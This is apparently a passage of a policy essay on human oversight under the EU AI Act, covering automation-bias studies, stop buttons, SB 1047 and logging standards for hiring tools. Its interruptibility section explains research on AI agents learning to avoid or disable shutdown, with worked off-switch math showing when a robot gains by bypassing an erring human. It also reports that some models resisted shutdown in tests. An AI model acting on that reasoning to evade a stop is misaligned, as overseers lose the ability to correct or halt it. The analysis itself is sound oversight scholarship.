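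The outcome requirement is also flawed, because it counts only the errors that the recruiter corrects. Suppose she now corrects 16 of the 20 errors but has also become suspicious of the tool and wrongly changes 5% of the 380 correct rankings. That creates 19 new errors. With the four she missed, the total is 23, compared with 20 from the tool alone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, avoids this flaw because it requires effective oversight to reduce the risks that human intervention introduces as well as those from the AI.

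Measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch is also harder than setting a required percentage. If a test contains only 20 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points either way. With 200 errors it falls to about 6 points, but the test becomes long and expensive. In hiring, people may also disagree about which rankings are wrong. A tester can plant clear errors, such as by having the tool overlook a licence that the job requires, but real errors are often subtler, so reviewers will probably do better in the test than at work. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that there is no ground truth for "safe enough" from which to derive a threshold.

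Someone must also decide whether the provider or the employer is responsible for the test result. The provider can test the tool with recruiters who see 100 files a day, and the employer can then give its recruiter 400. Neither has clearly broken a rule unless the instructions for use state the workload for which the test result holds. TechDispatch (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, advises organisations to give reviewers sufficient time. It also treats human operators' ability to do the task as an assumption that may fail. A standard could turn this advice into a requirement that the provider state a maximum number of cases per hour.

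The timing of the review matters too. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which turns Article 14 into questions for recruitment systems, asks whether oversight takes place after each critical step or only at the end. If the tool filters out some applicants and then ranks the rest, a recruiter who sees only the ranking can't reinstate anyone the filter removed. A review of the whole system, such as a monthly comparison of rejection rates between groups, could detect a pattern that she would never notice by reviewing individual files. But it would come too late for the people rejected that month, so a hiring system probably needs both individual and system-wide review.

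### An agent that takes thousands of steps

Now suppose the company replaces the ranking tool with an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking a long series of steps on its own. The agent searches for candidates, reads their profiles, writes to them, arranges interviews and sends rejections. It takes 6,000 steps in an eight-hour day. The recruiter looks at its work once an hour, by which time it has taken another 750 steps.

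Approving each step is impractical because, at ten seconds per step, she would need almost 17 hours to approve a day's work. Checking once an hour is feasible, but she may catch an error too late. If the agent sets a faulty search filter just after she checks, it may pass over suitable people for hundreds of steps and send rejections she can't take back, by which point the ability to "override" an output is of little use.

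The three categories in prEN 18229-3 offer a way to divide the work. The company could make the agent hold every rejection until the recruiter approves it. At two minutes each, 120 rejections a day would take her four hours, which is a lot but possible. Alerts could cover unusual behaviour, such as a sudden fall in the number of candidates found, and she could review the search filters afterwards. This works only if the provider has correctly identified which steps do serious or irreversible harm. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers of agents to pay particular attention to the draft standard on risk management. The oversight draft also starts from risk scenarios, so a risk that the provider overlooks is likely to go without oversight.

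Agents also make the clause on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention" important. It might require a provider to restrict what a system may do when people can't react in time, or it might let the provider carry on after documenting that they can't. An agent developer would much prefer the second version, and a few words in the clause could determine which one applies.

For an agent, the share of bad steps that a human catches is also a poor measure of success, because only a few bad steps cause harm. A better measure would be the harm done before someone intervenes, such as the number of suitable applicants who receive a rejection. Interruptibility determines whether the recruiter can halt the agent partway through, and the logs determine whether she can reconstruct its steps.

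### Do human reviewers correct automated errors?

The recruiter who finds only two errors in 20 is hypothetical, but experiments suggest that she is plausible. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened CVs for 16 occupations with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with unbiased recommendations, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they favored the same group up to 90% of the time. Some were influenced even when they thought the recommendations were poor. Taking a short test of unconscious associations beforehand increased the selection of candidates who did not fit common stereotypes by 13%, so task design can help somewhat. The participants made simulated choices online, and professional recruiters with a stake in the result might do better.

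Professionals can be misled too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

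Training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial used six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a language model, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average diagnostic scores were about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Because only half the cases had flawed advice, the effect on those cases was probably about twice the overall gap. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped, only that a sizeable effect remained after it.

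All three experiments used deliberately wrong or biased advice, often more of it than a good product would produce. Rarer errors could be harder to catch, because a reviewer who has seen 200 sound recommendations in a row has less reason to doubt the next one. A standard therefore can't copy a catch rate from these results, but they make it hard to defend requiring only an override button and a training leaflet.

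### Which wording would secure effective oversight

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads Article 14 as a "capability standard", meaning that the law requires a human to be able to override the system, and argues that a regulator can verify this no better than a client can. This seems too pessimistic, because although an authority can't see into an overseer's mind, the experiments above measured this ability by giving people flawed outputs and recording what they did. A provider can run a similar test and keep the results for the authority.

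The Act already contains a basis for such tests. Article 9, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires testing to ensure that a system complies with all of Section 2, which includes Article 14. The tests must use metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance. The JRC also expected the oversight standard to lead to "verifiable outcomes" and to set criteria for testing whether the measures reduce risk, with people involved in the tests where required. It accepted that a standard can't prescribe oversight measures for every system.

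The best objection to outcome requirements is that they are expensive to test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) contrasts checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take far more resources and depend on the context. The expense would burden a start-up more than Google, and both might lobby for a checklist. A fixed pass mark for all sectors would also be arbitrary, because missing one error in five may be tolerable when sorting CVs but unacceptable in a medical device.

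A standard could avoid both problems by setting a minimum requirement without a universal percentage. It could require the provider to test the system with people like its intended overseers, at the workload stated in the instructions for use, and to show that they and the system together cause less harm than the system alone. The recruiter who raised the number of errors from 20 to 23 would fail this test, even though she met the 80% target. The provider would set a stricter threshold where the risks call for one, and would repeat the test after changes that could affect the result. A small test would be enough for low volumes or modest risks.

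Process requirements would still be necessary, because nobody can override a ranking without a control for doing so, and some harms are too rare to measure in a test. The crucial question for prEN 18229-3 is whether its clause on automation bias requires a particular test result or only that a test be done. If it requires only a test, a provider could find that reviewers miss nine errors in ten, file the report and still conform to the clause.

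## Interruptibility: what counts as being able to stop an AI system

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to intervene in a high-risk system's operation "or" interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". Because of that "or", a provider could argue that a control that slows the system down, or sends its decisions to a person first, is enough without a way to stop it.

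The Act doesn't define a "safe state" either. For a factory robot, it usually means standing still. But if a hiring agent has told 150 of 300 applicants about a changed interview date, stopping it immediately leaves the other 150 with the wrong date.

Stopping an AI system is also easy to confuse with other responses to a failure. The table applies each response to the hiring agent from the previous section.

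| Action | What happens to the hiring agent | Place in the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | It ends its work, and a person must start it again | Article 14(4)(e) |
| Pausing | It waits and can carry on where it left off | Not mentioned |
| Overriding one output | The recruiter interviews someone it ranked low, and it keeps running | Article 14(4)(d) |
| Rolling back | The company undoes earlier steps, such as rejections | Partly in Article 14(4)(d), which covers reversing an output |
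| Withdrawing | The provider takes the product off the market | Separate rules on withdrawal and recall |

A provider that offers only a pause button might claim to satisfy Article 14(4)(e), since a paused agent has come to a halt. But the agent still has its passwords and task list, and anyone who presses "resume" restarts it. The EU's machinery law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), separates these cases more carefully, with different headings for normal, operational and emergency stops.

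### The emergency stop on a machine

Machine designers work from a much more exact text. ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015), requires an emergency stop that a person can trigger with a single action. It must be available at all times and override every other function, without impairing protective ones such as the release of trapped people. The stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and the reset must not start the machine.

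The most useful requirement for AI may be that an operator can press the stop button without first considering the effects. The designer has to work those out in advance, because the operator may be frightened and have only half a second to react.

The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop — Principles for design* (2006), sets detailed requirements for emergency stops. The button must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and must latch mechanically. Every operator station must have one unless the risk assessment shows otherwise.

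Control Design's trade article *Standards and options for e-stops* explains the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a related standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, while category 2 leaves the power on. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, because a machine can restart after a category 2 stop without any further step. Cutting the power immediately isn't always safest. A heavy flywheel can keep spinning for a long time without power, so it is better to brake it before cutting the power.

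Exact rules also let regulators reject products. *Emergency Stop Devices* (2015), a paper approved by the European Commission's machinery working group, concludes that the "flap stop" on small machines such as bench drills does not qualify as an emergency stop. The device is a yellow flap that covers the start and stop controls and has a red mushroom-shaped button on it. It looks like an emergency stop, but an operator can leave the flap open, and then the stop isn't available.

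Under ISO 13850, the designer chooses the stop category and the rate of deceleration from a risk assessment, so no single stopping time applies to all machines. But the standard specifies exactly what the stop overrides, how long it lasts and what a reset may do. An ISO committee wrote it, which shows that private standards bodies can produce strict rules, although the committee had the advantage that anyone can see whether a machine has stopped.

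### The controllability specification for AI

The nearest equivalent for AI is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024). Under this specification, a system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A "control point" is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a switch. In an "out of control state", the system can't receive or carry out instructions, perhaps because the connection has failed. The specification treats uncertain states as unsafe.

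The wording is less precise on the points most likely to cause disputes. A safe state is one "that does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control", but the definition doesn't specify who must find the consequences unwanted. A company might object to halting a marketing campaign because it would lose sales, while the people receiving the messages would be glad to see them stop.

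TS 8200, like the AI vocabulary ISO/IEC 22989, does not require the controller to be human, and its introduction deliberately leaves open who or what is in charge. Control should "ideally" be transferred within "reasonable" time limits and with minimal interruption to the AI system. ISO 13850 has the opposite priority, since its stop overrides everything else the machine is doing. TS 8200 gives engineers a good list of things to consider and includes clauses on requirements and testing, but its definitions are so loose that an inspector would struggle to fail a product.

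### What a stop clause for AI would have to settle

A European standard on human oversight could specify behaviour as exactly as ISO 13850 does. The answers for AI in this table, including the numbers, are illustrative.

| Question | Emergency stop on a machine | Possible rule for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Who may stop it? | The operator and others who could need to | Any assigned overseer, without a manager's approval |
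| How quickly? | Depends on the risk assessment | No new steps after two seconds, and a full halt within a time that the provider states |
| How far does the stop reach? | The whole machine, with exceptions | Every copy and helper program working on the deployer's tasks |
| What happens to work under way? | Movement stops without creating new hazards | The provider lists what the system finishes, cancels or reverses |
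| How does it restart? | A person resets the stop, then starts the machine | A named person checks the unfinished tasks first |
| How do people test the stop? | Designers consider the need for periodic tests | Overseers trigger it at random moments under a full workload |

An agent can start copies of itself, and a stop may not reach them. The hiring agent takes 750 steps an hour, so if a stop needs a minute to work, the agent takes another 12 or 13 steps. If it has also given work to 20 copies that run at the same speed, and the stop doesn't reach them, together they take another 250 steps every minute until someone notices.

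A strict time limit for stopping a system could favour large developers. A company that runs its own model can cancel jobs on its servers, whereas a start-up that rents a model can halt its own program but may have to wait for the supplier to cancel jobs already running on the supplier's servers. The standard could require model suppliers to offer a cancel function, but Article 14 puts its duties on the provider of the high-risk system, which may not be the company that supplies the model.

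### When a system gains by avoiding the stop

Unlike a saw, an AI system that learns or pursues a goal might act to prevent someone from pressing its stop button. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, a 2016 paper by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside is therefore worth 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner would rather have the boxes brought in. Another robot might learn to disable its stop button.

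Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't distort what it finally learns. Such an agent comes to choose the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again, however often people have interrupted it before. This depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning, a common method, estimates an action's value as if the agent will take the best available action next, so a forced shutdown doesn't lower the estimate. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, even if that action is forced. Sarsa therefore isn't safely interruptible, though a simple change makes it so.

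The proof requires the stop button to fail some of the time early in training, because the agent must explore in order to learn. On one schedule that satisfies the proof, the button works 90% of the time once the agent has been in a situation 100 times, and 99% after 10,000 times. This conflicts with ISO 13850, which requires a machine's emergency stop to work every time. A provider could avoid the conflict by finishing the training before release, but not if the system continues to learn in use.

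Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when a robot would do best to leave its off switch alone. The robot's goal is to do what is best for a human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the human a chance to switch it off. Let U be the action's value to the human, and let being off be worth 0. If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never the worse option:

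E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over the possibilities as the robot estimates them. The left side is the value of waiting, since the human allows the action if U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. The right side is the value of the robot acting at once or switching itself off, whichever is better.

Suppose the robot puts a 60% chance on the action being worth 10 and a 40% chance on −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human prevents the bad outcome. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

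This changes if the human makes mistakes. If she chooses wrongly in a share q of cases, waiting is worth 6 − 10q, and the robot does better to bypass her once she errs more than 40% of the time. A more confident robot has less reason to wait. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10q, so an error rate just above 5% is enough to make bypassing her the better choice. Many of the reviewers in the experiments on human oversight erred far more often than that. (The paper uses a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake.)

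An AI system is sometimes right to bypass the human. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) adds that a robot with too much uncertainty asks about everything, which makes it too inefficient to be useful.

When a human and an AI assistant each have information that the other lacks, their best joint plan can include cases in which the assistant acts without asking, even if the human is perfectly rational. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a person who wants to delete files. Only she knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the deletion code suits.

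Researchers disagree about how much resistance to shutdown matters for real systems. The usual argument for expecting it is that a system can achieve almost any goal better if it keeps running. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that a system may also have goals that conflict with self-preservation, such as respect for human preferences. Some leading models resisted shutdown in some situations in recent tests, but Thorstad considers this weak evidence that they would resist when the result would be catastrophic.

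A standard can guard against the possibility without settling that dispute. It could require the stop to run on equipment and accounts that the AI system has no permission to change, and require testers to look for attempts to delay or evade the stop. TS 8200 partly does this, since it treats the controlling part as a separate system from the AI. Article 14(4)(e) mentions neither precaution.

### "Full shutdown" in California

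California's legislature has had to decide how far a shutdown should reach. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". In the version Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, this meant halting all copies and derivatives on computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person", but the bill didn't make clear which person. Supporters of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, objected that a developer can't switch off a copy on a stranger's computer.

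The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August, limits a full shutdown to training and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". This reasonably answers the objection, since a law shouldn't require the impossible. But it also means that a developer who releases a model's files has fewer copies it must be able to stop.

Another change broadened the duty. An earlier draft of the bill exempted developers from the shutdown requirement for models they could reasonably show to lack hazardous capabilities. A California State Assembly committee analysis proposed removing the exemption, and the final bill doesn't have it.

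Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* reports that Anthropic was behind many of the last amendments. A leading developer therefore influenced the bill, but this doesn't establish who asked for the words "controlled by a developer", which the open-weight objection is enough to explain.

The final version of SB 1047 also required developers to consider, when shutting a model down, whether this could disrupt critical infrastructure. The concern is legitimate, but ISO 13850 handles such risks better by making designers deal with them beforehand. SB 1047 did this only in part, by requiring developers to describe in advance the conditions under which they would carry out a full shutdown.

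Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no shutdown requirement. It makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

### A hosted model, a downloaded model and a payment

Suppose 500 employers use hiring tools built on one model, which its developer runs in its own data centres. A recruiter at one company notices a fault and presses stop. This should halt her company's tool, including any jobs waiting on the developer's servers, but not the other 499 tools. ISO 13850 allows for this kind of partial stop by letting each button control a clearly marked section of the machinery. SB 1047 dealt with the case where the developer turns the model off for everyone. Both kinds of stop are necessary. Without the developer's stop, recruiters at all 500 companies would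 have to discover a fault in the model separately.

An employer using a downloaded model can stop its copy by switching off its own computers, but the developer can't stop that copy. Taking the files off the developer's website would only prevent new downloads. Under the final wording of SB 1047, a developer could complete a "full shutdown" while thousands of downloaded copies kept running. Article 14 works better in this case because the provider of the hiring system must build in a way to stop it, whoever trained the model.

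An agent is harder to stop halfway through a payment. Suppose the hiring agent is booking a venue for interviews, and the recruiter presses stop after it has paid a €400 deposit but five seconds before it expects confirmation. If the agent halts at once, as in category 0, the deposit has been paid but nobody knows whether the venue is booked. If it pauses but keeps access to the company's card, as in category 2, it can start spending again as soon as someone resumes it. A category 1 stop works best here because the agent starts nothing new, waits a few seconds for the booking to succeed or fail, records the result and then loses access to the card.

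TS 8200 calls the ideal an "atomic operation", which a system is guaranteed either to perform or not to perform. A database can guarantee this for its own records, but an agent can't guarantee it for a bank and a venue that belong to other companies. The agent can ask for a refund, but the venue may refuse, so a stop can succeed even when the rollback fails.

If a clause let an agent "complete the current task" before halting, a provider could define the task as filling the vacancy, which might take weeks. The clause would have to refer to a single payment and set a time limit of, say, ten seconds. When restarted, an agent with no record of the first payment may book the venue again and pay another €400.

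## Logging: what must be recorded and who decides

A log is a file in which a system records events as they happen. If a recruiter stops a hiring agent partway through its work, she can use the log to find out which applicants the agent has already rejected.

Article 12 of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for" the automatic recording of events over their lifetime. Under the article, the logs should help to identify when a system may become a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may change so much that it counts as substantially modified. They should also help the provider to monitor the system after it goes on the market, and the deployer to monitor it in use.

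The Act lists what a log must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification. The log must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. For all other high-risk systems, the level of traceability must be "appropriate to the intended purpose". As aai-institute's *Record-keeping* guide notes, the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

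The words "technically allow for" also leave a gap, because a system that can keep a log but is supplied with logging switched off arguably satisfies Article 12. The deployer would have to switch logging on only if the instructions for use required it.

### How long companies must keep logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs that their systems generate, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July amendments kept both retention periods. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires.

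Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. The provider or the employer will hold most of a hiring tool's logs, depending on whose computers it runs on. A provider that builds its tool on another firm's language model may have neither the model's internal records nor a right to see them. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on information and technical access, but leaves the details to them. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* warns that a lack of such information can make it hard for the provider to prove compliance and for the employer to oversee the tool.

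A national authority can use a reasoned request to demand access to the logs that a provider controls. Article 12 does not give this right to the people the system makes decisions about.

### Documentation, monitoring and explanation

Technical documentation describes how the provider designed and tested a system, and a log records what the system did on a particular day. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority investigating a job applicant's rejection three years later could read how the tool was supposed to score applicants, but the employer may have lawfully deleted the log of how it scored that applicant.

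Monitoring often relies on logs, but a company that stores logs and never reads them is not monitoring anything.

Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, notes that this right has applied since 2 August 2026, but the duties on logging and technical documentation start only in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Those duties could supply the evidence for an explanation. Until they start, an employer may have to explain a decision to an applicant even though its software kept no record of it.

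### "Event" and "traceability" in the European draft

The draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is meant to turn Article 12 into requirements that a provider can follow. Its opening part is free at iTeh Standards, and the full text costs €90.50 or more from DIN.

The draft defines an event as a "change of states of any type" or a change in a particular set of circumstances. An expected change that fails to happen also counts, such as when a recruiter was supposed to confirm a rejection and never did. This is a sensible addition because an investigator would want to find missing human checks.

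But a definition this wide covers almost everything a computer does, so it can't determine what belongs in the log. The draft's examples are changes in sensor readings, processor use, accuracy, security status and data quality. They don't include a decision about a person, although the definition would cover it.

The draft takes its general definition of traceability, the ability to trace an AI system and its history, from EN 18286. In a note, it defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct from the logs "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning". The account is sufficient if "a competent authority or provider" can verify that the system's operation conformed to the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose.

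This note serves authorities and providers. It omits deployers, although their monitoring is one of the three purposes in Article 12. That omission may do little harm, since another clause repeats all three purposes and a later one covers events that support the deployer. The note also omits people who contest a decision, and the draft's table of contents lists no clause that would fill that gap.

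The note's test is also narrow. Suppose a hiring tool has marked down applicants with career breaks since it went on sale. The tool is running as the provider sold it and for its intended purpose, and a log that shows these two facts is "sufficient" under the note. But a woman who lost an interview because of her maternity leave could not learn the reason from that log.

Article 12 doesn't mention the affected person either, and a supporting standard can reasonably stay close to the article. But the drafters chose to define sufficiency by conformity with the product as sold, which the Act did not require. Outsiders can't tell who proposed the note or why.

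### The provider sets the level

Clause 5.2.2 of the draft requires the provider to determine the level of traceability appropriate to the system's intended purpose. The provider must also check the hazardous situations it has identified against a table that attaches extra duties to certain characteristics. The term comes from the draft on risk management, prEN 18228, which defines a hazardous situation as a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard, or potential source of harm.

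The first row of the table applies if any identified hazardous situation could lead to irreversible harm. The provider must then ensure that logs last until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. The free part of the draft ends partway through this row.

That duty could be valuable because an applicant may discover only after a year that a tool discriminated against people like her, when a log kept for six months is already gone. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm even if the victim doesn't know about it, so discrimination she hasn't discovered qualifies.

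But the provider's own analysis determines whether the duty applies. A provider that never identified unfair rejection as a hazardous situation has nothing to compare with the table. One that did could argue that the harm is reversible because the applicant can apply for other jobs. An applicant who missed the only opening in her town would disagree, but applicants take no part in the analysis.

Other clauses may restrict the provider more. The contents list published by DIN includes a table called "Summary of events to log", a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, and separate clauses on events that indicate risks or substantial modifications. If those clauses use "shall" to require logging of specific events, a provider will have much less freedom than clause 5.2.2 alone suggests. They will add little if they only require the provider to select events based on its risk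 analysis.

The enquiry ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026, according to Serbia's ISS. The result does not appear to be public. iTeh Standards lists 30 May 2027 as the publication date, about six months before Article 12 starts to apply. The Commission would still have to assess and cite the standard in those six months.

If the national members approved the draft, CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 shortcut means the note on traceability will enter the first edition unchanged. The drafters were clearly working under pressure. Most pages of the logging draft carry the wrong number, prEN 18226-1, and the risk management draft still refers to the logging draft by its old title.

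### What ISO/IEC 24970 adds

Much of the technical detail is in SC 42's logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970. Smith (2026) writes in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international standard supplies the technical foundation, while prEN 18229-1 places it within the AI Act and adds the annex that links its clauses to the law. By June 2026 the international text had reached the final draft stage, but neither standard was finished.

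The European draft, prEN 18229-1, lists ISO/IEC 24970 among its normative references, so some or all of that standard's content becomes a requirement for anyone who follows the draft. A provider seeking the presumption of conformity on logging would have to read both.

The version that went to ballot in November 2025 describes decisions about people more directly than the European draft does. It lists outputs and decisions among the possible contents of a log, gives a user's override of the system as an example of an event, and mentions "user redress" as a possible objective of logging. A typical entry has a time, a source, an event type code, the data itself and a severity indicator. The draft's first clauses are free at iTeh Standards.

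Few of these details are firm requirements. "User redress" is one of several examples in a sentence that uses "should". The system "shall" make it possible to trace connections between events, but only if this is necessary to manage risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible. A provider could use any of these three conditions to justify logging very little.

According to VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, later clauses of the draft require logs to record error codes, messages, details of how the system handled a failure and, where privacy permits, user identities. The draft imposes no fixed format, and the sample data structure in its annex is optional. These requirements help an engineer find a malfunction, but they are less useful when the software worked correctly and the decision was unfair.

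The draft contains one good check on the provider. The technical documentation "shall" explain and justify the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. A provider that records almost nothing must therefore at least give its reasons in writing, where an authority can read them.

### A log of 20,000 job applications

Suppose an employer uses a screening tool on 20,000 applications in a year. The tool extracts data from each CV, scores the applicant against the vacancy and produces a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision. The table compares two logs that the provider could build. The log sizes are rough estimates for ordinary text, including labels.

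| Field | Size per application | Minimal log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application number, type of vacancy, time and any error code | 0.15 KB | Yes | Yes |
| Version of the tool | 0.05 KB | Yes | Yes |
| Data that the tool extracted from the CV | 5 KB | No | Yes |
| Selection criteria in force for the vacancy | 0.1 KB | No | Yes |
| Score, rank and cut-off for the shortlist | 0.1 KB | No | Yes |
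| Main factors behind the score | 2 KB | No | Yes |
| Recruiter's identity, files opened, changes and final decision | 0.6 KB | No | Yes |
| Total for 20,000 applications | | 4 MB | 160 MB |

Keeping a copy of every CV, at 300 KB each, would add 6 GB to the fuller log. It would all still fit on a cheap memory stick, and cloud storage would cost roughly 12 cents a month, at about two cents per gigabyte.

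Suppose an applicant for a warehouse job has the forklift licence the vacancy requires. She listed it in a side column of her CV, and the tool failed to extract it. She scored 41, below the cut-off of 60, and the recruiter never opened her file.

In the minimal log, her entry contains a number, a vacancy type, a time and a version, but no error code, because the software ran without a fault. It looks the same as the entry for a correctly scored applicant. In the fuller log, the extracted data includes no licence, the missing licence is listed as the main factor behind the score, and there is no record that anyone opened the file. She or the employer could find the mistake in a few minutes by comparing this log with her CV.

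| Who asks | Question | Minimal log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Was the tool running in the version that the provider assessed? | Yes, answerable | Yes, answerable |
| Regulator | Did the tool reject older applicants more often? | No | Partly, as graduation years hint at age |
| Deployer | On which applications did the tool go wrong? | Only those with an error code | Many more, by checking a sample against the CVs |
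| Deployer | Do recruiters ever overrule the tool? | No | Yes, answerable |
| Rejected applicant | Did the tool read my CV correctly? | No | Yes, answerable |
| Rejected applicant | Did a person look at my application? | No | Whether someone opened it, but not how carefully they read it |

A provider could plausibly argue that the minimal log meets the note on traceability, because it shows which version ran and on what kind of vacancy. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) similarly argues that a record can satisfy the letter of the Act's logging duty and still fail to support human oversight. The paper considers Article 14 a better legal basis for richer records, because a provider can't show that oversight of a decision was possible if the records omit what the overseer needed to know.

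The last field in the fuller log, on the recruiter, is the easiest to forget because it concerns a person rather than the software. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and errors are insufficient when people and AI make decisions together. It proposes also recording when authority passes between the system and a person, where a person was supposed to check the result, and who was responsible for the final decision. The paper illustrates this with an invented hiring case, so it is still unclear how well the scheme would work in a real company.

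The "main factors" in the fuller log are only as reliable as the tool's method of producing them, and a language model's stated reasons for a score may not be what produced it. Also, no one can use the log to detect discrimination by sex or ethnicity without linking it to data on those characteristics, which employers often don't hold.

### When an agent makes the decision

Agents' decisions are harder to log because they are spread over many steps. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when several agents share a task, no single log captures the complete decision, so an investigator has to collect records from each agent.

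Even a complete list of steps may not show which one caused the outcome. Mahale demonstrates this with an artificial chain of four steps. The second step retrieves information, the fourth usually acts on it, and the first and third have no effect. The result is a number between 0 and 1, and in the run under investigation it was 1.

Rerunning one step and all the later ones, then measuring the change in the average result, can't distinguish the decisive second step from the useless first one. The average falls by 0.5 in both cases, because rerunning the first step also reruns the second.

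The investigator can tell the first two steps apart by reusing the random numbers that the later steps drew in the original run, but only if the log contains them. The useless first step then has an effect of 0, and the decisive second step still has an effect of −0.5. Even then, on about one run in ten, the fourth step does the opposite of what the second step indicated, so the two effects cancel out and the second step also appears to have no effect.

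This mathematical example shows that a provider can log every action and still lack the data needed to find the cause of an incident. Nobody can add the missing data afterwards, so the choice of what to record has to be right beforehand. The example doesn't establish how often real agents would mislead an investigator.

### How much should the provider decide?

Providers have good reasons to want discretion over what to log. High-risk systems range from CV screening to medical devices, and a log field that is essential for one may be meaningless for another. The introduction to the ISO/IEC draft adds that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is running. A fixed list could be out of date within a year and give companies a reason to record nothing else.

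Cost is a weak argument against logging for the hiring tool, but a serious one for some other systems. A video camera recording four megabits a second produces about 43 GB a day, or nearly 8 TB in six months. A company with a thousand cameras can't be expected to keep everything. Logging can also slow a system down, and engineers have to build, secure and maintain it.

Privacy is a stronger objection to the fuller log. The log is a second collection of personal data on 20,000 people, most of whom will never complain, and a thief could steal it. It also records how the recruiter works, which her employer could use to monitor her. EU data protection law requires a company to limit personal data to what it needs, so it cannot lawfully log everything. But the company can comply by encrypting the log, restricting access and deleting it on schedule, and these measures protect applicants better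 than a log with too little detail to help them.

Trade secrets are a fair reason not to publish the scoring method or give it to a competitor, but a poor reason not to record the score, because Article 21 requires authorities to keep confidential whatever they obtain from a provider. An applicant can also check the data the tool extracted from her CV without learning how the tool weighs it.

Letting providers decide what to log creates a conflict of interest, because the log may later be used as evidence against them. A provider that records less has less to explain to an authority and less to fear in court, while applicants and employers bear the consequences. Employers could insist on better logs when they buy, but a small firm has little bargaining power and may not notice what is missing until its first dispute. Different formats also make it harder for an authority to compare two products.

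A provider that logs too little risks being found in breach of Article 12, and it may lack the records to defend itself against false accusations. The risk of being found in breach shrinks once the Commission cites the standard, because a provider that chose its own logging level by the prescribed procedure could then invoke the presumption of conformity.

### How regulators did it for cars

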